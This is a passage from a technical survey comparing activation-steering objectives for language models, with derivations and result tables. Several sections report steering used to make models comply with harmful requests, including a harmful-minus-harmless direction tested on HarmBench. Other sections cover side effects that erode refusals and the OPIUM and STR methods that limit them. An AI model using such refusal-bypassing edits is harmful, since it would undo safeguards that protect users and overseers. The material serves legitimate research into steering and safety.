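The positive and negative replies in AxBench's training set answered different instructions and so did not form pairs. To make pairs, Wu and colleagues generated ordinary replies to the 72 instructions that already had a wanted reply. They compared RePS, BiPO and the language-modelling loss on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using vectors, ReFT and LoRA. RePS gave consistently better steering than the other two. When they used the edits to suppress a concept, RePS and the language-modelling loss did about equally well on the Gemma-2 models, and RePS did better on the larger Gemma-3 models.

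Bao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a trained strength. Their overall scores for vectors that act on every token stand below next to the published ones:

| Model and layer | Language-modelling loss, sampled α | RePS, sampled α | Language-modelling loss, trained α | RePS loss, trained α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.821 | 0.886 |
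| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 0.798 | 0.947 | 0.919 | 0.982 |

"Sampled" means that each training step draws α at random from a list and that a search picks the final value afterwards. The sampled scores for the two Gemma models come from Wu and colleagues, and all the others from Bao and colleagues. RePS is 13 to 19 per cent better with a sampled strength but only 4 to 8 per cent better with a trained one, so part of the apparent effect of the loss depends on how α is set during training. The preference loss still does better in every comparison, and it also does better for vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens.

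As on Gemma-2-2B, the treatment of α seems to matter more than the choice between these two losses. Bao and colleagues report a score of only 0.024 for the language-modelling loss at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with α fixed at 1.

The preference loss scored higher but also did more damage to other abilities, at least on Gemma-2-9B. Bao and colleagues tested the vectors with trained strength on a short version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93 per cent of the problems unsteered, 8.6 per cent with vectors from the language-modelling loss and 4.2 per cent with vectors from the preference loss. On Qwen2.5-32B the two losses did about equal damage, leaving accuracy at 6.6 and 6.9 per cent. Neither loss includes examples that require correct arithmetic.

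### The output of a classifier

Both of these losses require gradients through every layer between the site and the output. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, need gradients only through a small classifier. They record activations at the last token of texts in several styles and train an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units to tell the styles apart. During generation, their method, K-Steering, changes each activation by a step down the gradient of a loss computed from the classifier:

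h' = h − α ∇L(h)

L(h) = mean logit of the styles to avoid − mean logit of the styles to produce

A logit is the classifier's raw output for a style, before any conversion to a probability. Only the classifier is trained, on labelled texts, and a user can request any combination of styles without further training.

If the classifier were linear, with a logit of w·h for the wanted style, the gradient of L would be −w everywhere and the rule would reduce to h' = h + αw, which is ordinary steering along a probe's weights. With a non-linear classifier, the gradient depends on h, so each activation gets its own direction instead of a fixed v. Repeating the step several times with a shrinking α follows the classifier's curve more closely. Oozeer and colleagues found that this helps when the steps are small, but several large steps can degrade the text.

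For removing a style they use a different rule. With g as the gradient of the unwanted logit,

h' = h − 2((h·g)/(g·g)) g

Directional ablation would remove this component by subtracting it once, whereas subtracting it twice reverses its sign.

Oozeer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compile one set of questions that a model can answer in six conversational tones and another that suits ten debate styles. They steered Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B towards one, two or three styles at once, with one step at one layer. For each combination of styles and each method, they used a 12-step search to find the largest α at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. K-Steering produced more of the requested styles than contrastive activation addition on all three models. Contrastive activation addition has to average the difference-in-means vectors for several styles, which dilutes each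 of them.

These tests measured success with a second classifier of the same design, which was trained on separate data and read the final layer. The method may therefore change the classifiers' outputs more than it changes the text, as steering along the probe that subtracts noise would. Reading the final layer reduces this risk, because the edit has to persist through the layers in between.

To check the text itself, Oozeer and colleagues gave a judge model samples from the cases where the classifier measured the largest difference between K-Steering and contrastive activation addition. The judge agreed with the classifier about which method was better in 10 of 15 cases. Agreement should have been easiest in these cases, but random guessing would produce at least that much agreement about 15 per cent of the time.

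### The activations that a prompt produces

A prompt that asks for flattery also changes the model's activations, and it usually works. Heyman and Vandeputte use those activations as the target. Let x be an ordinary prompt, x' the same prompt with a steering instruction, and y' the reply that the model writes to x'. They run the model on the reply twice, once after each prompt, and subtract:

Δᵢ = h(x', y')ᵢ − h(x, y')ᵢ

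This is the edit that the instruction made at token i of the reply. Its size varies greatly between tokens. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the edit was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn flattering, and close to zero at many other tokens. Adding the same αv to every token can't reproduce this variation.

Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt steering replacement (PSR) therefore adds a gate, which computes a separate strength for each token from its activation:

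h' = h + αλ(h)v, with λ(h) = ReLU(w·h + b)

Training adjusts v, w and b to minimise the squared difference between the activations after this edit and those after the steering prompt, summed over the edited layer and all later ones. One version edits a single layer, while another edits every layer and jointly trains a separate v, w and b for each.

The data are pairs of prompts, plus replies that the model writes itself, so nobody has to supply target texts. For personality traits, 20 questions and five instructions gave 100 steering prompts, with ten replies to each. A judge then removed the replies that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. PSR therefore learns only from replies where the prompt worked, so it could outperform the prompt. During training, α is the judge's rating of the trait in the reply, and afterwards the user sets it.

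To find out what the squared error contributes, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same edits with the language-modelling loss on y' instead. The table gives the results for edits with the gate:

| Test and model | One layer, language-modelling loss | One layer, squared error | All layers, language-modelling loss | All layers, squared error | Steering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.6 | 66.8 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
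| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| Format, Phi-3-mini | 62.8 | 29.3 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 72.5 |
| Format, Gemma-2-2B | 54.9 | 39.0 | 68.7 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| Format, Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 22.3 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 61.8 |
| Format, Gemma-2-9B | 66.1 | 47.5 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.720 |
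| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.667 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 1.120 | 1.054 |

The first three rows give a judge's scores, out of 100, for how strongly the replies showed each trait (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The researchers tuned the strength of each edit until its replies were as coherent as those to the steering prompt, so the comparison is fair. Including the versions without the gate, squared error beat the language-modelling loss in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both losses beat a difference in means, which scored between 29 and 35.

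The order reverses for the format tests from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, which use a script to check requirements such as writing in lower case, using no commas or answering in JSON. With one edited layer, edits trained with the language-modelling loss averaged 62 per cent and those trained with squared error averaged 35. Heyman and Vandeputte found several types of instruction for which the squared error barely fell during training. In these cases, an edit with one direction per layer is apparently too simple to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations, so training it to match them produces a poor imitation. The language-modelling loss doesn't constrain the intermediate activations, so the edit can produce the same output in a different way.

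Even on these tests, the accuracies slightly overstate how well the language-modelling loss performed. On Gemma-2-9B with all layers edited, the two losses were almost level in accuracy, but coherence was 82.3 for the language-modelling loss and 95.1 for squared error. The researchers also fixed α at 1 for the format tests to allow a fair comparison with an earlier method, and a search over α might have changed the order in some rows.

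Results on AxBench are mixed. Squared error did better when all layers were edited, but when only layer 20 was edited, it did clearly worse on Gemma-2-2B and clearly better on Gemma-2-9B. Layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way through the smaller model and less than halfway through the larger one, which may matter, but nobody has tested this. The gate does not always help. Squared error at one layer of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.903 without it, slightly more than with it. On the format tests, though, the gate raised the accuracy of single-layer vectors trained with the language-modelling loss from 11–19 per cent to 55–66 per cent.

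Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how far each method's activations were from the prompted ones, relative to the size of the prompt's own edit, so an unsteered model scores 1. In Llama-3.2-3B steered towards sycophancy, single-layer edits scored above 1 at the edited layer but below 1 later on, so later layers partly reduced the mismatch. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer PSR trained with squared error produced activations closer to the prompted ones than paraphrases of the prompt did.

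A constant edit at all layers also came close to imitating the prompt, but its learned vectors were quite different from PSR's. Two different sets of directions can therefore imitate a prompt about equally well, so a low squared error doesn't show which direction the prompt itself uses in a given layer.

### A reward for what the model does

The rating of a single reply has no useful gradient, but the average rating over randomly sampled replies does. Reinforcement learning has long used this fact. If G is the reward for an action a that a network π picks in situation o, then

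∇ E[G] = E[G ∇ log π(a | o)]

The reward can be any number, including a judge's verdict, because only the log-probability has to be differentiable. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, take this gradient with respect to an activation and average it into one vector:

v = E[(G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)]

Here b is a typical reward, which the method subtracts to reduce noise, and G sums the rewards that follow the action. The data are a small batch of recorded behaviour with scores. The method takes one gradient step and sets α so that the network's choices change by a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence.

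The first test uses a small grid with an upper and a lower route to a goal. A network trained only to reach the goal took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried to make it prefer each route in turn, using recordings of its successful runs. The methods they tried included contrastive activation addition, K-Steering and COAST, which builds a matrix from the activations of successful and failed runs.

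| Method | Share taking the upper route, steered up | Share taking the lower route, steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steering | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The contrastive methods do no better than a random vector because the network's activation at the fork depends only on the current position, so it is the same in runs that go up and runs that go down. The difference in means there is h − h = 0. Averaging over whole runs gives a nonzero vector, but it represents squares that the network visits after the fork. The gradients of log π(up) and log π(down) differ even though the activation is the same. Policy Gradient Steering still reached 0.81 when it edited only the layer that the contrastive methods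 edited, so the second layer it normally edits doesn't explain the gap.

The argument only partly applies to language models. Two replies to the same prompt also share their activations until their first differing token. But contrastive prompts usually put the difference in the instruction, so the activations differ before the model starts to write. Panickssery and colleagues took their vectors from activations at an answer letter, after the choice, and these vectors still changed the model's choices on new questions. The gridworld result fits better with the weak vectors that Ye and colleagues got from answers alone.

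Poupart and colleagues tested the method in the gridworld, chess and football, so their results don't show how it compares on a language model. There, the action would be the next token and π would be the model's distribution over tokens. If a wanted reply y⁺ were rewarded +1 and an unwanted reply y⁻ were rewarded −1, the terms in the formula would sum to the gradient of log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻). A simple preference loss starts from the same difference. A reward's possible advantage is that it can score replies the model has just written, which would close the gap left by teacher forcing.

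A reward may measure something other than the desired behaviour. In a football simulator, Poupart and colleagues rewarded completed passes when fitting a steering vector for a team that rarely passes. The team's completed passes rose from 6 to 30 per match, while its average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4, although there were too few matches to tell whether the team got worse. Steering can also fail to increase the rewarded behaviour. For another team, steering towards more completed passes reduced them from 70 to 28. Poupart and colleagues attribute such failures to the recordings used for fitting and to the difficulty of working out which player's action earned a reward given to the whole team.

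### The size of the change, without labels

All of these losses require someone to say in advance what the model should do. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (MELBO), drop that requirement. They look for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations in a later layer as much as possible:

maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

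where zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t when v acts on an earlier layer. The data can be a single prompt with no reply. After finding one vector, they look for the next among directions perpendicular to it, and so collect a list of vectors that each do something different.

The idea is that most directions have little effect downstream, so one with a large effect probably triggers something the model has learned to do. The objective doesn't guarantee that the result is useful or even readable. Much depends on the length R, because a vector that is too short has no noticeable effect and one that is too long makes the model produce nonsense. Someone has to read the steered texts to find out what each vector does.

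Oozeer and colleagues tested a later method by Mack and Turner, deep causal transcoding, which also learns its vectors without labels. They learned 256 vectors for each model and used a classifier to pick the one that most increased each wanted style, so the selection step did need labels. The chosen vectors produced more of the requested styles than an unsteered model did. They tied with K-Steering for combinations of three tones on Mistral-7B, but K-Steering did better in every other comparison.

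## How can an objective limit side effects?

A loss that targets a behaviour doesn't necessarily penalise damage to unrelated abilities. For example, Gemma-2-9B mostly lost its ability to do arithmetic when steered with the vectors of Bao and colleagues. Siu and colleagues limit such damage outside the objective, by discarding settings that change ordinary next-token probabilities too much. Adding a preservation term to the objective is another way to limit it, and can leave the direction that represents the concept unchanged.

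### Weighting the edit by what it disturbs

In plain addition, one vector both represents the concept and determines where the activation moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separate these two roles in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They fix a concept direction d of length one and require the new activation x to have a chosen alignment with it, dᵀx = c. Among the activations that meet this requirement, they look for the one that disturbs other features least.

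If f is the direction of another feature, the edit changes the activation's alignment with f by fᵀ(x − h). The average square of this change over all non-target features is the collateral damage, which gives the problem

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to dᵀx = c and ‖x‖ = ‖h‖

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

The solution is easiest to find without the constraint on length. Let δ = x − h be the edit and s = c − dᵀh the required shift. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must be parallel to d. Otherwise some small change to δ would lower the cost without affecting the shift. So δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, and the required shift determines which multiple:

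δ = s Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The cost of this edit is s²/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

For example, let Σ = diag(4, 1), so that a change in the first coordinate has four times the penalty of an equal change in the second. Let d = (1, 1)/√2 and s = 1. Plain addition moves the activation by d, which is (0.707, 0.707), with a penalty of 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. For the weighted edit, Σ⁻¹d is (0.177, 0.707) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d is 0.625, so δ is (0.283, 1.131). Its penalty is 4 × 0.08 + 1 × 1.28 = 1.6. The weighted edit is 17 per cent longer than the plain one, but its penalty is 36 per cent lower. If the penalty were the same in every direction, the two edits would be the same.

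Nobody can list all the features of a language model, so Σ must be estimated. One option is to use the features of an SAE, weighted by how strongly they fire, but this requires an SAE for every edited layer and ignores features that fire together. Nguyen and colleagues instead run the model on ordinary web text, record 100,000 activations at each site, scale them to length one and average hhᵀ. The objective then penalizes changes more heavily along directions that the model uses often or strongly.

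To keep the length fixed, the method also scales the activation to length one, edits it, and then restores its original length. The allowed activations then form something like a line of latitude on a sphere, with d as the pole. The search starts at the point on this latitude closest to h, which is also the result of rotating h directly towards or away from d, a method known as Slerp. It then moves along the latitude to reduce the objective. The full method is called COAST. The method in the gridworld comparison has the same name but builds its matrix differently.

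Measuring disturbance by alignment can count a feature as undisturbed when the edit changes it. In the earlier probe example, where both coordinates contain the same noise, the concept's direction is d = (1, 0). If the concept and the noise are independent and average zero, Σ⁻¹d points along (1, −1), the same direction as the misleading probe. Adding (1, −1) doesn't change the alignment with the noise direction (1, 1), so the objective counts the noise as undisturbed. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so this edit adds twice the required amount of the concept and removes some noise, while the plain edit along d adds only the concept.

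Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by making four instruction-tuned models comply with harmful requests. The direction at each site was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They measured success on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and side effects on six small benchmarks of 100 questions each, which include arithmetic and common sense. At equal success, accuracy was up to 20 per cent better than with plain addition. The comparison with Slerp is more informative, because Slerp differs only in ignoring Σ. These are averages over all tested strengths, in per cent:

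| Model | Harmful compliance, Slerp | Harmful compliance, weighted | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

Σ makes very little difference here, so the weighted edit's advantage over addition probably comes mostly from features it shares with Slerp, such as the fixed length. The researchers took only one step along the latitude for each activation, and an exact solution might do better. They also multiplied the target c by the size of each activation's existing alignment with d. The edit could therefore weaken or reverse that alignment but never strengthen it, so the results are weak evidence about adding a concept that is absent from the activations.

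On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. But this correlation comes from varying the edit's strength, and a stronger edit increases almost any measure of distance. It therefore doesn't show that weighting by Σ predicts damage better than the plain length of the edit would.

Alignment between steering directions also seems to predict side effects poorly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects. Steering towards one behaviour sometimes increased a second, while steering towards the second suppressed the first. The dot product of two directions is the same in both orders, so it can't account for this asymmetry. Weighting by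 web text also gives little protection to a feature that matters for safety but rarely fires on that text.

### Preserving the rest of the next-token distribution

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure disturbance in the model's output instead. Their method, dual steering, edits the final activation h, from which the model computes the probability of each token y as

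p(y | h) = exp(h·γ_y − A(h))

Here γ_y is the token's output vector and A(h) makes the probabilities sum to one. They start with a linear probe w for a concept, such as whether the next word is female rather than male. They then fix the probe's reading and minimise the change in the output distribution:

minimise KL(p(· | h₀) ‖ p(· | h)), subject to w·h = c

where h₀ is the activation before steering and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

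The gradient of this divergence is φ(h) − φ(h₀), where φ(h) is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens. At the minimum it must be parallel to w, for the same reason as before:

φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tw

Dual steering adds the probe's weights w to the average output vector, whereas ordinary steering adds them to the activation. For a small edit δ, the divergence is about ½δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the output vectors under the current token probabilities. The best small edit is therefore a multiple of C⁻¹w, which is the formula for the weighted edit with C in place of Σ. Unlike Σ, C depends on the current context and changes as the edit proceeds.

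The theorem also covers what happens to everything except the concept. Suppose the model continues "He is my" with "father" at 0.54, "mother" at 0.06 and "friend" at 0.40. Ideally, steering from male to female would give "father" 0.06 and "mother" 0.54, and leave "friend" at 0.40. An edit that gives 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60 has the same ratio of mother to father, but it has also moved probability to an unrelated word. Park and colleagues compute the off-target distribution by merging each pair into one item, here "parent" at 0.60 and "friend" at 0.40. They show that the total divergence splits into two parts:

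KL(total) = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

where m is the original probability of all the pairs together, 0.60 in the example. The constraint fixes the concept part, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target part.

This proof requires the probe to give the exact probability of the concept for every activation. It also requires the male–female ratio to be the same in every pair, so that "father" and "mother" have the same ratio as "uncle" and "aunt". Real probes and text meet these conditions only approximately. Without them, dual steering still minimises the total divergence for a given probe reading, but the off-target change may not be the smallest possible.

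An exact solution may not exist. If the model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", C contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of C and take many short steps, estimating C at each step from the 20,000 most probable of about 262,000 tokens.

The researchers tested four changes in Gemma-3-4B: verbs to the third person, to the -ing form and to the past tense, and English to French. More than 300 word pairs defined the concepts. They also steered MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, for example from dogs to cats. They followed each edit until the concept's probability reached 0.9999, and measured the total probability of the pairs, the off-target divergence and changes in the ranking of off-target items. Dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution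 better than plain addition. In one text ending in "to build and", steering towards the third person with plain addition shifted much of the probability onto the word "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

The advantage depends on the direction. When w was an ordinary difference in mean activations, plain addition also preserved the total probability of the pairs and kept the off-target divergence low for several concepts, although the ranking could still change. The language tests used only contexts where the three most probable tokens belonged to one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They measured one next-token distribution at a time, so they don't show whether whole replies improve. The theorem also doesn't apply to edits in middle layers, where most steering is done.

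### Matching two reference behaviours

Some side effects appear on prompts unrelated to the steered concept. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering towards harmless goals, such as answering in JSON, can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The output distribution changed most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a model would normally begin a refusal.

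Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, address this by naming the behaviour to protect and supplying prompts that test it. They start with a vector v_A from contrastive activation addition and train a new vector v with the loss

L(v) = ‖z(x_A; v) − z(x_A; v_A)‖² + λ‖z(x_B; v) − z(x_B; v_B)‖²

Here z is the activation at the last prompt token in a later layer. The new vector v should have the same effect as v_A on the ordinary prompts x_A. On the harmful prompts x_B, it should match the effect of a reference vector v_B, which is zero if the goal is to behave like the unsteered model. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. After each training step, the researchers rescale v to the length of v_A, so that training can't satisfy the second term just by shrinking v.

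The same v acts on both sets of prompts, which limits what this loss can achieve. Suppose v always changed the later activation by Jv, for some fixed matrix J. The loss would be ‖Jv − Jv_A‖² + λ‖Jv‖², which is smallest when Jv = Jv_A/(1 + λ). With λ = 15, v would have a sixteenth of v_A's effect on ordinary and harmful prompts alike. Fixing the length of v might not prevent this, because the rest of v could point in directions that hardly affect the later layer. OPIUM can therefore work only if the layers in between respond differently to v on the two sets of prompts.

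Objectives seem to limit side effects in some cases. Aravindan and colleagues trained vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct, using 32 ordinary and 32 harmful prompts, and tested harmful compliance on 320 HarmBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original corrigibility vector raised compliance from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent, and removing the refusal direction from the vector didn't fully undo the increase. With OPIUM, compliance was 28.4 per cent when the loss compared activations at layer 22, 26.6 per cent at layer 24, 32.2 per cent at layer 26, and 34.1 per cent when the loss compared the model's final output. The preference for corrigible answers was 69 to 71 per cent in all four cases. The researchers have no principled rule for choosing the layer, and the choice determines whether compliance ends up above or below the unsteered rate.

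On Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM reduced compliance with harmful requests from 25.6 per cent without steering to between 16.9 and 19.7 per cent when steering for corrigibility. The drop may be welcome, but a perfect match to the unsteered model would have left the rate at 25.6 per cent. Raising λ also didn't reliably protect the model. On Qwen, when the loss compared final outputs, compliance rose from 33.1 to 34.7 per cent as λ went from 10 to 25. The distance between activations at one token is evidently a rough proxy for whether the model refuses harmful requests.

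The same loss can also correct the opposite problem, a refusal vector that makes the model reject harmless requests. The original refusal vector then provides the reference on harmful prompts and the unsteered model provides it on harmless ones. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Model and vector | Full answers to harmless requests | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 56.3 | 32.5 |
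| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 61.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 39.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 41.0 | 20.3 |

On Qwen, OPIUM restored more full answers than had been lost but removed almost three quarters of the safety gain. On Llama, it restored less than half of the lost answers and removed half the gain. Unsteered Qwen complied with 28.7 per cent of harmful requests in the first experiment and 32.5 per cent in this one, so small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

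OPIUM protects only the behaviour covered by its second set of prompts, and neither term tests arithmetic or fluency. The two references can also conflict. For instance, if a vector is meant to make the model answer in French, refusals should be in French too, but matching the unsteered model would favour English.

### Changing the network that receives the vector

Yu and colleagues include the preservation term when they train the network, so that people can fit steering vectors afterwards with their usual methods. Supervised transcoder replacement (STR) replaces the MLP at the steering layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. The Gemma transcoders have 65,536 features and the Llama one has 131,072. Steering changes only 256 features, which the researchers choose beforehand by comparing positive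 and negative examples of the target behaviour.

They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector u, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The loss has three terms with equal weight:

L = L_target(steering on) + L_protect(steering on) + L_fidelity(steering off)

The target term rewards corrigible answers. The protection term is the divergence from the original model's token probabilities on harmful requests, so it penalises any change that steering makes to those replies. The fidelity term is the same divergence measured without steering, averaged over the target examples, the harmful requests and general instruction text. After training, the researchers freeze the transcoder, discard u and fit new vectors.

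They compared contrastive activation addition (CAA), a vector trained only to produce corrigible answers, and OPIUM. The protection data came from one collection of harmful requests, and the tests below used 1,073 requests from three others. "Original" and "STR" refer to the network that received the vector, and all figures are percentages:

| Model and vector | Corrigible preference, original | Corrigible preference, STR | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, STR |
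|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 77.1 | 78.5 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAA | 80.3 | 79.5 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, target-only | 79.7 | 79.6 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, OPIUM | 80.7 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 76.7 | 79.3 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAA | 83.2 | 82.2 | 25.8 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, target-only | 74.1 | 84.7 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 80.8 | 80.2 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
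| Gemma-3-12B, none | 73.2 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CAA | 81.5 | 84.1 | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, target-only | 82.0 | 84.1 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, OPIUM | 81.4 | 84.1 | 26.3 | 12.4 |

STR reduced harmful compliance in every row with a steering vector. The only unclear case is OPIUM on Llama, where the 0.9-point reduction has a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 2.8 points to an increase of 1.0. The table also provides a test of OPIUM by another group. OPIUM almost eliminated the rise in compliance that CAA caused on the original Llama, but most of the rise remained on the two original Gemma models.

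Part of STR's advantage may come from weaker steering. The replacement raised the corrigible preference even without a vector, by 5 points on Gemma-3-12B, so the vectors had less to add. Compared with the same network unsteered, CAA raised the preference by 3.2 points in the original network and 1.0 in the replacement on Gemma-3-4B, by 6.4 and 3.0 on Llama, and by 8.3 and 5.9 on Gemma-3-12B. The vectors are the same size, but their effects can still differ. A weaker vector in the original network might also have caused less harmful compliance, and a comparison at equal gains would show how much of the difference weaker steering explains. The target-only vector on Llama is an exception, because it lowered the preference in the original network and raised it by 5.5 points in the replacement.

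STR leaves each method's loss unchanged, but it isn't a general-purpose replacement. The researchers used corrigibility data to choose the features and train the transcoder, and they tested no other target. Their only measure of side effects is harmful compliance, which would also fall if the model refused too many harmless requests. The fidelity term covers general text only when steering is off, so no term in the loss protects abilities such as arithmetic while the vector is active.

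## Can activation statistics predict where to steer?

Choosing layers by steering the model and rating its replies can take thousands of trials. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so there are 4,960 ways to choose three of them, even at a single steering strength. The activations recorded to produce the steering vector can cover every layer, and calculating a statistic from them takes little compute, so several groups have looked for a statistic that predicts which sites work well without running the steered model.

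Using the same layer for every concept can work badly. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best steering layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 80 layers, the best layer was 5 for a professional tone, 24 for talking like a person with feelings, and 45 for constantly referring to charts.

### Heads where the concept is readable

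Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a LLaMA model answer more truthfully, trains a separate probe on each attention head. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) re-ran this method for comparison in *Locus*. In their version, each probe learns from a head's last-token activations on half of the examples and classifies the other half, and then the halves swap roles. The score is

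accuracy = correctly classified held-out examples / all held-out examples

and the method steers the K heads with the highest accuracy.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) applies a similar test to layers. It uses the steering vector itself as the classifier and edits a layer only if the classifier's F1 score is above 0.7:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of examples labelled positive that really are positive, and R is the share of positives that the classifier finds. This threshold is low because, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, labelling everything positive gives P = 0.5, R = 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The test also uses the same examples that produced the vector, which makes the score higher than it would be on new ones.

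Both scores assume that a concept is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. If two heads carry the concept perfectly but later layers use only the first head's output, probes on the two heads are equally accurate, yet editing the second head changes nothing. All the scores in this section have this weakness to some degree, because they come from an unsteered model and don't measure how the output responds to an edit. Activation patching, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use to rank heads, measures a response directly.

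Tallini and colleagues found high probe accuracy in many heads and layers, for three models and three tasks, so accuracy does little to narrow the choice of where to steer. When they steered the heads with the most accurate probes to make deepseek-7b less toxic, its rate of toxic replies rose from 24.1 to 33.2 per cent.

### Heads that write the concept's words

Tallini and colleagues propose LocUS, which scores a head by what it adds to the residual stream. A head that adds the output vectors of "terrible" and "wonderful" makes those words more probable, so it can affect sentiment directly.

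The method first needs a list of words related to the concept. It scores each word w by

p₊(w) log [p₊(w) / p₋(w)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the word's frequencies in the positive and negative texts. It keeps the 70 highest-scoring words, repeats the calculation with the two sets of texts swapped, and combines the lists. Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit then measures how much of a head's output these words can explain:

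1. Run the model on texts that show the concept and record the head's output on each, rescaled in the way that the model rescales its final activation.
2. Find the listed token whose output vector best matches all the recorded outputs taken together.
3. Approximate each output by a multiple of that vector and subtract the approximation.
4. Find the token that best matches what remains, approximate the original outputs again using both tokens, and subtract.
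5. Continue until there are 50 tokens.

All the texts have to share the same tokens, though each text can use different multiples of them. The head's score is the share of its output that the tokens explain:

E = 1 − ‖Y − UC‖² / ‖Y‖²

where Y contains the recorded outputs, U the chosen output vectors and C the multiples.

Suppose a head's outputs on two texts are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2), and the list has two words with output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared entries of the outputs sum to 19. The first word accounts for 9 + 4 = 13 of this, the second accounts for 1, and neither accounts for the third coordinate, so E is 14/19, or about 0.74.

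LocUS keeps every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean score, so nobody has to choose K. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it kept between 32 and 49 of about 1,000 heads.

The full method also restricts the edit inside each head to the directions of the chosen words. The table leaves out this restriction in order to show the effect of the heads alone. It gives the percentage of toxic replies, the percentage of positive continuations to film reviews, and a sycophancy score out of 100. The aim was to lower all three:

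| Task and model | Unsteered | Difference in means, all layers | Heads chosen by ITI | Same number of heads, chosen by LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Toxicity, deepseek-7b | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 3.6 |
| Toxicity, Llama-8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| Positive reviews, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 1.2 |
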